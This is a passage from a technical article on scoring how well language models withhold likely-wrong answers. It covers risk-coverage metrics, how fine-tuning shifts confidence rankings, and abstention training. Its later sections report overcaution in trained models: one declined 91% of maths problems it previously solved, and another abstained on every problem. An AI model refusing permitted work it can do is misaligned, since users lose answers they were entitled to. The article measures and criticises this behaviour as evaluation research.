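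A model that abstains on every question has a hallucination rate of zero, the best possible. Its net score is also zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for another 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that never answered would therefore get a third of the marks available for the test.

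The net score also sets the penalty for errors. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and an abstention earns nothing. Chow's formula then gives *t* = (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The hospital in the earlier example wanted answers only when they were more than 80% likely to be right, so a model could raise its net score by answering cases that the hospital would rather send to a doctor.

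Sometimes a pair of these numbers can settle a comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher. Ignoring partly correct answers, Astra gave fewer answers overall but more correct ones. Filtering Sol's answers could not have added correct ones, so at Astra's coverage Sol would have made more errors however well its scores ranked its answers. If Astra's accuracy had fallen along with its hallucination rate, only the curves could have shown which model was better.

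### Three areas under the curve

Researchers who want to compare many models or scores usually reduce each curve to an area. If *Eᵢ* is the number of errors among the *i* most confident of *n* answers, AURC is the average selective risk over all ranks:

AURC = (1/*n*) Σ *Eᵢ*/*i*

For Model A this is 0.222. For Model B it is

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 2/8 + 2/9 + 2/10) / 10 = 0.327

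AURC is the hospital's expected risk if it picks one of the ten coverages at random. Ranking the answers at random gives, on average, an AURC equal to the full-coverage risk, which is 0.40 for Model A and 0.20 for Model B. So Model A's scores rank its answers better than chance, and Model B's rank them worse.

Excess AURC is a model's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. A perfect ranking gives 0.113 for Model A and 0.031 for Model B, so their excess AURCs are 0.109 and 0.295. The subtraction is meant to remove the effect of accuracy and leave only ranking quality, but it doesn't fully do so. For a large test set with full-coverage risk *r*, a perfect ranking has an AURC of *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*) and a random ranking has an AURC of *r*. Random scores therefore have an excess AURC of −(1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), which is 0.049 for a model with 5% errors and 0.306 for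 a model with 40%, even though the scores are equally useless in both.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed AUGRC as a replacement. It divides the errors let through by all inputs, as Chow did:

AUGRC = (1/*n*) Σ *Eᵢ*/*n*

Model A's running error counts add up to 15, which gives 15/100 = 0.15. Model B's add up to 13, which gives 0.13.

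| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-coverage risk | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.375 | A |
| AURC | 0.222 | 0.327 | A |
| Excess AURC | 0.109 | 0.295 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.15 | 0.13 | B |

Model A scores the right answer higher in 19 of its 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is about 0.79. Model B does so in 6 of its 16 pairs, so its AUROC is about 0.38, which is worse than chance.

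AUGRC can be split into a part for ranking and a part for the number of errors. With accuracy *a* at full coverage:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *a*)²/2 + (1 − *a*)/(2*n*)

Traub and colleagues give the first two terms, and the third is a correction for small test sets that approaches zero as *n* grows. The first term is the penalty for poor ranking, which is 0.05 for Model A and 0.10 for Model B. The other two terms depend only on the number of errors and add up to 0.10 for Model A and 0.03 for Model B. By this measure, Model B is better because halving the errors more than makes up for its worse ranking.

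### The weight of one confident error

AURC reaches the opposite verdict because of a single answer. An error at rank *k* counts in the selective risk at rank *k* and at every rank after it, where it adds 1/*k*, then 1/(*k* + 1), and so on down to 1/*n*. Its contribution to each area is:

AURC: (1/*k* + 1/(*k* + 1) + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

AUGRC: (*n* − *k* + 1) / *n*²

| Rank of the error | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
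|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Model B's error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to its AURC, more than Model A's four errors combined. An error at rank 1 adds more to AURC than an error does on average across all ranks, and the ratio grows with the test set, from 2.9 with ten questions to 7.5 with 1,000. In AUGRC, the same ratio is always below 2.

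If Model B's errors move from ranks 1 and 8 to ranks 4 and 5, the number of wrongly ordered pairs stays the same, so AUROC is still 0.375 and AUGRC is still 0.13. But AURC falls from 0.327 to 0.194, which is better than Model A's.

Traub and colleagues consider this a flaw. They set five requirements for a summary of the whole curve:

1. It reflects both the model's accuracy and its ranking quality.
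2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It judges ranking by how far the order is from the best one, as AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score.
5. It works with any measure of error, including ones that suit rare classes or image outlines better than plain accuracy.

AURC fails the second and third requirements, and AUROC fails the first because it ignores the number of errors. AUGRC meets all five, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers wrote the requirements and designed AUGRC in the same paper.

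The researchers compared 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. On five of the six, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which scores were in the top three. The rankings under each measure were mostly stable when the researchers resampled the test images 500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the system with lower accuracy and worse ranking quality had the better AURC, because a few of the other system's 446 errors came near the top of its ranking. The researchers looked at the images behind those errors and found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. A few grading mistakes can therefore decide an AURC comparison. If the grader had wrongly marked Model B's top answer as incorrect, fixing that grade would cut the model's AURC from 0.327 to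 0.034.

A hospital might want a heavy penalty for confident errors. Model B's worst error is its most confident answer, so any threshold that withholds it also withholds the other nine. A hospital that plans to accept only the most confident answers will operate at the left end of the curve, where confident errors make up most of the risk. For that hospital, AURC correctly ranks Model A above Model B.

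The reply is sound for that kind of user, but it doesn't justify AURC as a general measure. AURC gives coverages below 10% the same weight as coverages above 90%, and few hospitals would install a system that passes nine questions in ten to a doctor. An error's weight also depends only on its rank, so a trivial slip at rank 1 adds almost nine times as much to AURC as a fatal dose at rank 8. A hospital that knows roughly what coverage it will use can average the selective risk over that range only. From 70% to 100% coverage, the average is 0.317 for Model A and 0.204 for Model B. At 10% and 20% coverage, the average is zero for Model A and 0.75 for Model B. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for the same purpose.

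### When AUROC is enough

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved that for two models with the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve everywhere if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve everywhere.

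This is because both models have the same numbers of right and wrong answers to accept. If they accept equally many answers and one accepts fewer wrong ones, it must accept more right ones, so it is ahead on both plots. The theorem covers only cases where one curve dominates. When the curves cross, the areas can rank the models differently even at equal accuracy, as they did when Model B's errors moved to ranks 4 and 5.

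When two models differ in accuracy, AUROC can rank the less accurate one higher. Ding and colleagues took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 test photographs and made worse versions of it by changing its least confident correct predictions to wrong ones. With 300 changed, accuracy fell to 92.3%, but AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the extra errors all had low confidence scores and were easy to separate from the remaining correct predictions. AURC correctly got worse, by 38%. AUGRC, calculated from the same accuracy and AUROC, also gets worse, by about 10%.

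Suppose we reverse the experiment, so that training corrects 300 answers the model was unsure about and changes nothing else, as successful fine-tuning might. AUROC falls from 0.981 to 0.937, yet the new model's selective risk is no higher at any coverage and is lower once coverage reaches the corrected answers. A drop in AUROC after fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't show that the model has become less safe to use with a threshold. Ding and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure when the underlying models differ. Traub's group disagrees with them about AURC, but both groups reject AUROC as the only basis for such a comparison.

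### Estimating the area from a limited test

The AURC of a test set is an estimate of the value over all the questions that the hospital might receive. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what the estimate is aiming at. Over the whole population, AURC is a weighted error rate, in which the weight of an answer depends on the share *q* of inputs with higher scores:

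weight = −ln *q*

An answer has a weight of about 1 when 37% of inputs have higher confidence, 2.3 when 10% do, and 4.6 when 1% do. The weights average 1 over all inputs, so AURC is the ordinary error rate with more weight on confident answers.

A test set can only estimate *q* from ranks. Zhou and colleagues showed that the usual estimate of AURC is generally biased but approaches the population value at a rate of √(ln *n*/*n*). Going from 100 to 10,000 questions shrinks that quantity about sevenfold, while the uncertainty of a plain error rate shrinks tenfold. The largest weights are the hardest to estimate. With 1,000 questions, a weight's mean squared error is about 0.001 in the middle of the ranking and about 0.5 for an answer in the top 0.1%.

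They tested several estimators on photographs and Amazon reviews, using samples of 8 to 1,024 items. As the samples grew, the usual estimate approached the value for the full test set. SELE, a simpler lower bound that Franc and colleagues had proposed, stayed well below that value, and doubling SELE tended to give a result that was too high. A hospital should therefore compare two AURC values only if they were calculated with the same formula, and preferably on the same questions.

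Using the same questions also makes it easier to tell a real difference from luck, because an unusually hard set of questions affects both models. The hospital can draw *n* questions from its test set at random, allowing repeats, and compute both models' areas on that draw. It records the difference and repeats this a few hundred times. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the test hasn't shown which model is better. The procedure also works for selective risk at matched coverage, as long as the hospital resets the thresholds on each draw so that both models answer the same share of questions.

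### The gap to a perfect ranking

The area under a risk-coverage curve shows that one curve is worse than another, but not why. Rabanser and Papernot address this with the selective-classification gap, the difference at each coverage between a model's selective accuracy and the selective accuracy it would have if its answers were perfectly ranked. The average of this gap over all coverages is the excess AURC.

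The gap compares each model with its own best possible curve, so it isn't enough on its own to choose between models. At 70% coverage, Model A has a risk of 2/7, where a perfect ranking would give 1/7. Model B has a risk of 1/7, where a perfect ranking would give zero. The gap is 14 percentage points for both, although Model B makes half as many errors at that coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot proved that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

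- noise in the task itself, where even the best possible model would sometimes be wrong
- the limits of the model, which may be too simple to learn the right rule
- ranking error, where the scores put the wrong answers first
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical faults, such as incomplete training or a change in the kind of inputs

Noise can make the perfect ranking impossible to reach. Suppose experts split evenly on 200 of the hospital's 1,000 questions, and the grader picks a side at random for each one. Any model will get about 100 of them wrong, and no score can predict which ones. The gap from the perfect ranking will remain even with the best possible scores.

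The experiments varied some of these causes separately. On two sets of photographs, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking than a small one. The curves fell further short on images that human labellers disagreed about most. But the five terms give only an upper limit, and they affect one another, since a larger model often ranks its answers better too. A hospital therefore can't use the result to work out that, for example, 40% of its gap comes from poor ranking. The result also applies only when all errors count the same.

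A more direct check for ranking error is to train a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. Rabanser and Papernot link success at this task to the ranking term. If the second model predicts errors on new questions better than the existing confidence score does, the hospital can lower the curve by using the second model's predictions as the score.

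## Checking what ordinary fine-tuning did to the confidence scores

Most fine-tuning isn't designed to teach a model when to abstain. The hospital trains its model on medical questions so that it gets more of them right, and the confidence scores change as a side effect. The scores can get better or worse while accuracy rises, so the hospital has to check them separately.

### The before-and-after check

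The check compares two checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Both answer the same questions, none of which appear in the training data, and the same grader marks their answers. The hospital computes the confidence score with the same prompt and settings for both checkpoints, and reverses the sign of scores such as entropy so that a higher score always means more confidence.

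Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy on 1,000 questions from 80% to 86% but lowers AUROC from 0.80 to 0.76. Using the formula that splits AUGRC into a ranking part and an accuracy part, we find that AUGRC improves from 0.052 to 0.039. If AUROC had stayed at 0.80, AUGRC would have fallen to 0.034. The fine-tuned model is better overall, but worse ranking has cancelled about a quarter of the gain from accuracy.

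The fall in AUROC may be harmless, since correcting low-confidence errors can lower AUROC, as in the photograph experiment by Ding and colleagues. The hospital can check for this by grouping the questions according to how their grades changed after fine-tuning.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 770 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 90 | 110 |

Of the 880 questions whose grade stayed the same, both versions answer the same 770 correctly and the same 110 incorrectly, so any change in AUROC on these questions comes from the scores alone. If AUROC holds steady there, the overall fall comes from the 120 questions whose grades changed. If it falls there too, the scores now separate right answers from wrong ones less well. The hospital should also check the scores of the 30 newly wrong answers, since any that score highly will get past the threshold.

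Chance affects training as well as testing. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because the order of the examples and other details are random. A hospital with the resources should fine-tune several times, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes these details), and report how much the results vary.

### Ranking quality in 216 combinations

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports a check of this kind on 216 combinations of six models, three tasks and twelve confidence scores. The models range from BART-Base, a small model from 2019, to Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The tasks were English–Afrikaans translation, reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD, and school maths problems from GSM8K. The researchers trained on 7,000 to 10,000 examples until results on a small validation set stopped improving, and averaged the results over three seeds.

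A translation can be partly right, so the researchers needed a measure that works with graded quality. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It withholds outputs one by one, starting with the least confident, and plots the average quality of those that remain. It then compares the area under that line with the areas for a random order and a perfect order:

PRR = (area for the score − area for a random order) / (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

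A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. When every answer is simply right or wrong, PRR is a rescaled AURC:

PRR = (full-coverage risk − AURC) / (full-coverage risk − AURC of a perfect ranking)

For Model A this is (0.40 − 0.222)/(0.40 − 0.113), or 0.62, and for Model B it is −0.75. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it reflects ranking quality, although the researchers call it calibration.

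After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 combinations and rose in 104. Of these changes, 43 falls and 47 rises were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the direction of the change can't be predicted from the model before fine-tuning.

The even split arises largely because some of the twelve scores run in the opposite direction from the rest. The paper's appendix confirms that these scores, including entropy, are higher when the model is less confident, and that the researchers did not reverse them. For these scores, a fall in PRR usually means that the ranking improved. The PRR changes for average token probability and average token entropy are therefore nearly equal and opposite. For BART on SQuAD, one PRR rose by 0.626 and the other fell by 0.638.

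Five of the twelve scores generally moved with average token probability, and seven moved against it. Average token probability rose in 13 of the 18 pairs of model and task and fell in 5. If the five had always moved with it and the seven always against it, there would have been 100 rises and 116 falls, close to the published 104 and 112. The headline count is therefore very weak evidence of how often fine-tuning damaged the ranking.

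Average token probability has the right sign, so its results are easier to interpret. The table gives the change in its PRR after fine-tuning.

| Model | Translation | SQuAD | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Base | +0.209 | +0.626 | −0.467 |
| Flan-T5-Base | +0.335 | +0.128 | −0.473 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | +0.092 | +0.081 | −0.257 |
| Gemma 2-2B | +0.117 | +0.574 | −0.292 |
| Gemma 2-9B | −0.098 | +0.105 | +0.129 |
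| Qwen 2.5-14B | +0.155 | +0.126 | +0.220 |

The direction still varies, but four of the five falls are on GSM8K, where the evidence is weak. For each model, the PRR listed there before fine-tuning is the same for every score apart from its sign, and has no spread. This would happen if the model got every problem wrong before fine-tuning. PRR would then be zero divided by zero, because there would be no right answers to rank above the wrong ones.

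The sizes of these changes are also uncertain. An appendix table gives BART's PRR on SQuAD as 0.064 before fine-tuning and 0.345 after, a gain of 0.281 instead of 0.626. On GSM8K, the same table shows a gain of 0.024, but the main results show a large loss.

A more reliable comparison starts after the first epoch (one full pass through the training data), when the model has learned what kind of answer the task needs. From then to the end of training, the PRR of average token probability rose in 15 of 18 cases. Two of the three falls were smaller than 0.01, and the third, 0.115 for Llama on SQuAD, was about as large as the spread between seeds. Further training therefore usually improved how well this score ranked answers on the task the model was learning.

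The improvement wasn't steady. The researchers also trained each model for ten epochs and measured PRR after each one. For average token probability, the largest drop from one epoch to the next ranged from 0.020 to 0.200, depending on the model and task. The confidence score that worked best could also change during training. When Qwen was fine-tuned for translation, a score based on the ratio between candidate translations' probabilities did well in early epochs, but one based on their sum did better later. A hospital that picks its final checkpoint by accuracy alone could choose one whose confidence scores rank outputs poorly, so it should run the check on the checkpoint it plans to use.

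The researchers also measured AUROC directly, after fine-tuning the models on part of TruthfulQA. The AUROC of average token probability rose for four of the six models, including from 0.399 to 0.517 for Gemma 2-9B, but fell from 0.532 to 0.465 for Llama and from 0.687 to 0.553 for Qwen. The highest value after fine-tuning was 0.639, so average token probability remained a weak predictor of which answers were right. Across all twelve scores, the researchers counted 35 declines in 72 comparisons, but that count has the same problem with signs.

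### Why fine-tuned models become overconfident

Supervised fine-tuning reduces the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the target answer. At *p* = 0.90 the loss is 0.105, and at *p* = 0.99 it is 0.010. The model may already have been choosing the right answer at 0.90, so the extra confidence can lower the loss without raising accuracy. Over many examples, this sharpens the model's output distribution, giving the top answer a larger share of the probability. This can also happen on new questions, including those the model gets wrong. In an example from *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a model correctly answered with a confidence of 0.39 that lightning can strike twice in the same place. After fine-tuning, it answered with a confidence of 0.70 that lightning never does.

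Sharpening always threatens calibration, but it moves the risk-coverage curve only if it changes the order of the answers.

| Answer | Outcome | Before | After even sharpening | After uneven sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Sharpening the scores evenly ruins the calibration, because average confidence is now 0.935 and only half the answers are right. The answers stay in the same order, so the curve doesn't change, but all four now pass a threshold of 0.55 that used to withhold both wrong ones. The hospital has to reset its threshold after fine-tuning even when the curve hasn't moved. If the sharpening is uneven, a wrong answer ends up ranked above a right one, and the selective risk at 50% coverage rises from zero to 50%.

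How much a fine-tuned model's confidence exceeds its accuracy depends partly on what the model knew before fine-tuning. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested Llama3-8B on the training questions before fine-tuning it, using ten different prompts. They called a question known if the model's most probable answer was right every time, and unknown if the model never got it right, even with repeated sampling. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on six training sets of equal size, each with a different mix of known and unknown questions.

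The more known questions the training set contained, the worse the model's calibration became, both on the science questions it was trained for and on two other tests. When the set contained only known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 training steps while confidence kept rising. This makes sense because a model that already answers a question correctly has little to learn from it except to be more confident. Accuracy and confidence rose together when the set contained only unknown questions.

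Those results concern calibration, but Wang and colleagues also report one ranking result. After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.77 for the model trained on known questions and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown questions. The model trained on known questions was both overconfident and worse at ranking. Its average confidence was above 85% for right and wrong answers alike, which left little room for the scores to separate them.

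Developers can't easily avoid training on questions the model can already answer, since a stronger model will be able to answer more of any training set. Removing those questions doesn't reliably improve calibration either. When the researchers deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

Models can also be more confident when a question looks familiar. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tests whether BART and Flan-T5 were more confident on questions that resembled their training data. For BART on maths problems, the PRR between confidence and similarity was between 0.12 and 0.32 over ten epochs. There was no significant link for BART on translation or for Flan-T5 on maths. Even a weak link could affect ranking by placing a wrong answer to a familiar-looking question above a right answer to an unusual one.

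The researchers also looked at pairs of SQuAD answers that BART ranked correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next, even though the same answer was still better. In 80% to 90% of these pairs, at least one answer's confidence moved in the wrong direction although that answer's quality hadn't changed.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured a further effect of instruction tuning by comparing six models before and after it. The comparison used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and the main measure was expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate ECE, a tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is 95% confident in every answer and right on 80% of them has an ECE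 of 15 points.

On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, raised ECE by another 2.7 points. For Qwen3-4B, the two together raised accuracy from 68% to 73% and ECE from 4 to 24 points. The before-and-after check should therefore use the template that the hospital will use. If the original model had no template, the check should also include the fine-tuned model without one, because otherwise part of the change may come from the prompt format.

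Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned models how confident they were that a given answer was correct. The same answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. Average confidence was higher when it appeared as the model's reply, by 16 points with a self-check, 18 points with a stated percentage and 27 points with a rating in words.

These are calibration results, and they may not affect the risk-coverage curve at all. Every answer in the hospital's system is the model's own, and if each gets the same boost in confidence, the ranking stays the same. The boost would make the ranking worse only if wrong answers gained more than right ones.

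### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

Low-rank adapters change the model through a small addition to its weights, so they might disturb the confidence scores less than full fine-tuning does. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) gives some support for this. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For RoBERTa, a small language model, the average probability of the top answer was 0.96 after full fine-tuning and 0.76 with an adapter. These averages come from one model and one seed, and they measure the level of confidence, not how the scores rank the examples. In that run, the adapter version was also less accurate on the validation examples, at 54% against 67%. Both versions used the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, so the adapter version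 may have been less confident partly because it had learned less.

Steele also tracked training examples that 100 people had labelled. The loss on examples with strong disagreement rose during adapter training in all six models tested, but fell during full fine-tuning in the models that were also trained that way. Full fine-tuning apparently has enough capacity to learn the majority label even when people disagree.

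This could give adapters better ranking if they leave the model unsure about disputed questions. But the loss could also rise because the model has become confident in a different label, so these results don't show which method gives the better curve.

Wang and colleagues also measured calibration. On ARC-Challenge, Llama3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5 points and an accuracy of 81.4% with an adapter, compared with 29.8 points and 66.8% with full fine-tuning. The learning rate and other training settings also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the adapter alone.

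A third comparison found almost no difference between full fine-tuning and an adapter. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and then asked for its confidence on TruthfulQA. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The score got worse by 14.7 points with full fine-tuning and by 14.9 with an adapter.

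The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as on calibration and ranking. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 13.9 points with full fine-tuning and by 16.4 with an adapter. If a model always states 90% confidence, each right answer adds 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.81, so a 13.9-point fall in accuracy raises the Brier score by 11.1 points with no change in confidence. Extra wrong answers could therefore account for most of the damage in this experiment. None of the three comparisons shows that adapters protect ranking quality, so a hospital that uses an adapter still needs to check the model's confidence scores.

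### Repairing the scores

If the check shows a problem, the hospital can refit the score after fine-tuning or change how it fine-tunes. The usual refit, temperature scaling, helped only modestly in tests by Wang and colleagues. It lowered ECE from 11.2 to 9.9 points on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 20.5 to 15.4 on a small set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. A temperature fitted to one task often failed on others. Even when temperature scaling lowers ECE, it barely changes the risk-coverage curve.

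Refitting the confidence score improves the risk-coverage curve only if the new score ranks the answers better. The hospital could train a probe, or a regression like the one Phillips and colleagues used to combine a probe with semantic entropy. Either would need graded answers from the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change both the activations a probe uses and which questions the model gets wrong. A probe trained before fine-tuning may still work, but the hospital should test it against a new one before relying on it.

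Switching to a different score may be enough. For Flan-T5 on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning, *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports an AUROC of 0.610 for average token probability and 0.713 for the ratio between candidate answers' probabilities. The hospital should choose the score using a separate set of questions.

The other approach is to limit overconfidence during training. Wang and colleagues propose a method called CogCalib, which penalises overconfidence only on examples it classes as known. An example is known if the loss on it is below a cutoff, which CogCalib updates as the model learns. One version uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the right answer a little below 100% and spreads the rest over the other options. Unknown examples keep the ordinary loss, because penalising confidence on them made the model worse at its tasks.

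On OpenBookQA, this version cut ECE from 11.2 to 2.5 points and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 85.6%. Averaging three separately fine-tuned models cut ECE to 6.0 points and raised accuracy to 88.0%, but takes about three times the computing power.

Prashant and colleagues change only the learning rate. They showed mathematically that the damage a training step can do to a model's older abilities is limited by the learning rate multiplied by the square root of the current loss, plus a smaller term. Their method, FINCH, therefore sets

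learning rate = constant / √loss

so that the model takes small steps while the loss is high and larger ones as it falls. FINCH learned the facts about the invented authors almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with 83.3% accuracy against 83.5%, and its Brier score got worse by 9.1 points instead of 14.7.

| Remedy | Measured effect | What the measure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling (Wang and colleagues) | ECE 11.2 → 9.9 | calibration |
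| Averaging three models (Wang and colleagues) | ECE 11.2 → 6.0 | calibration |
| CogCalib with label smoothing (Wang and colleagues) | ECE 11.2 → 2.5 | calibration |
| Showing the answer as the user's (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues) | ECE lower by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the score | calibration |
| FINCH (Prashant and colleagues) | rise in Brier score cut from 14.7 to 9.1 points | calibration, ranking and accuracy together |

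FINCH's Brier score may have risen less than ordinary fine-tuning's mostly because its accuracy fell less. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning. For a model that always states 90% confidence, those falls would raise the Brier score by 2.1 and 11.1 points, leaving 7.0 points of FINCH's rise unexplained and 3.6 points of ordinary fine-tuning's. These figures are rough because real models don't always state 90%. Still, FINCH's smaller rise isn't good evidence that it preserved the confidence scores themselves.

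The same experiment included a method that skips the training tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With this method, the Brier score rose by only 1.9 points, largely because the model learned almost nothing. Its accuracy on the new facts was 53.8%, compared with 53.5% before training.

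## Fine-tuning a model to withhold its own wrong answers

Ordinary fine-tuning changes confidence scores as a side effect, but developers can also train a model specifically to abstain. Some train it to say "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong. Others train it to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, then withhold answers below a confidence threshold. Both methods can lower selective risk, but the reduction may come from better choices about what to withhold or from better answers overall. Better answers are useful, but they don't show that the model can detect its own errors.

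### Training a model to say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) describes an early method that uses supervised fine-tuning. Developers test the model on the training questions and note which ones it gets wrong. In one version, they then train it to refuse those questions with phrases such as "I do not know". In the main version, they train it to give the correct answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" if it originally got the question right or "I am unsure" if it didn't. At test time, "I am unsure" counts as an abstention.

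These labels describe the model before training, so they go out of date as it learns. The training can also make the model decline questions on other subjects that it used to answer correctly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with a version of this method on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and then tested it on school maths problems. The trained model declined 91% of them and solved 2%, whereas the original model had solved 83%.

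TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt earns a reward:

right answer: +1

abstention: 0

wrong answer: −1

Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward is above the average for that question, and less likely if it is below. Suppose the model makes two attempts, a wrong answer and an "I don't know." If everything except a right answer earned −1, both attempts would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from them. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the average is −0.5 and abstaining becomes more likely. If the model makes two more attempts and both are right, the average rises to 0.25, and abstaining on that question becomes less likely.

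An answer with probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. This is positive when *p* is above 0.5, the same cutoff as in Artificial Analysis' net score. The hospital that wants answers only when *p* is above 0.8 would need a different reward, such as −4 for a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved documents. Training cut the share of questions it answered wrongly from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised the share it answered correctly from 48.8% to 56.6%. Coverage fell from about 92% to 76%, and selective risk fell from 47% to 26%. The researchers attribute the extra abstentions to "a genuine recognition of the knowledge boundary", citing the trained model's 84.5% abstention rate on a set of questions that almost no method answered correctly. This evidence is weak because any model that abstains more will look better on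 a set where nearly every answer would be wrong.

A hospital that installed this model would get one operating point, 76% coverage and 26% risk on these questions. A full risk-coverage curve needs a scored answer to every question, and here the model gives no answer to 24% of them. The hospital could filter the remaining answers by confidence, but that would only lower coverage further. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tried this with Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training. The model answered only 20% of the questions in PopQA, one of their factual question sets, so its curve stopped at 20% coverage.

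### Why the answer rate is hard to control

Developers who want a different coverage can retrain the model with a different reward for abstaining. If that reward is *r*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when 2*p* − 1 is above *r*, so the cutoff for *p* is (1 + *r*)/2. The table compares the coverage that two teams got from the same three rewards. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B on CRAG, and Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

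| Reward for abstaining | Cutoff | Coverage, Wei and colleagues | Coverage, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 85% | 52% |
| 0 | 50% | 76% | 51% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 66% | 47% |

Wei and colleagues could control coverage fairly well by changing the reward for abstaining, but Zhang and colleagues could barely control it. In eight of the nine pairs of model and dataset that Zhang and colleagues tested, coverage varied by less than five points. In the ninth, reducing the reward lowered coverage from 46% to 38%, when it should have raised it. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of −1, which penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer, and the model answered nearly everything. When they raised the reward to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, and further increases changed it little.

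Part of this may be because the model is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on the rest, in which case cutoffs of 25% and 75% would select nearly the same questions. But two other papers give reasons to suspect that the training is also a cause.

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to comparing each attempt's reward with the average. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for abstaining. Suppose abstaining earns 0.5, and in eight attempts at an easy question the model gives six right answers and one wrong one and abstains once. The average reward is 0.81, which is more than abstaining earns, so abstaining becomes less likely. On a hard question with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is only 0.25, so abstaining becomes more likely. In training on maths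 problems, Qwen3-8B, which was already good at them, hardly ever abstained. Llama 3.1-8B was much weaker, and when abstaining earned 0.5 or more, it ended up abstaining on every problem.

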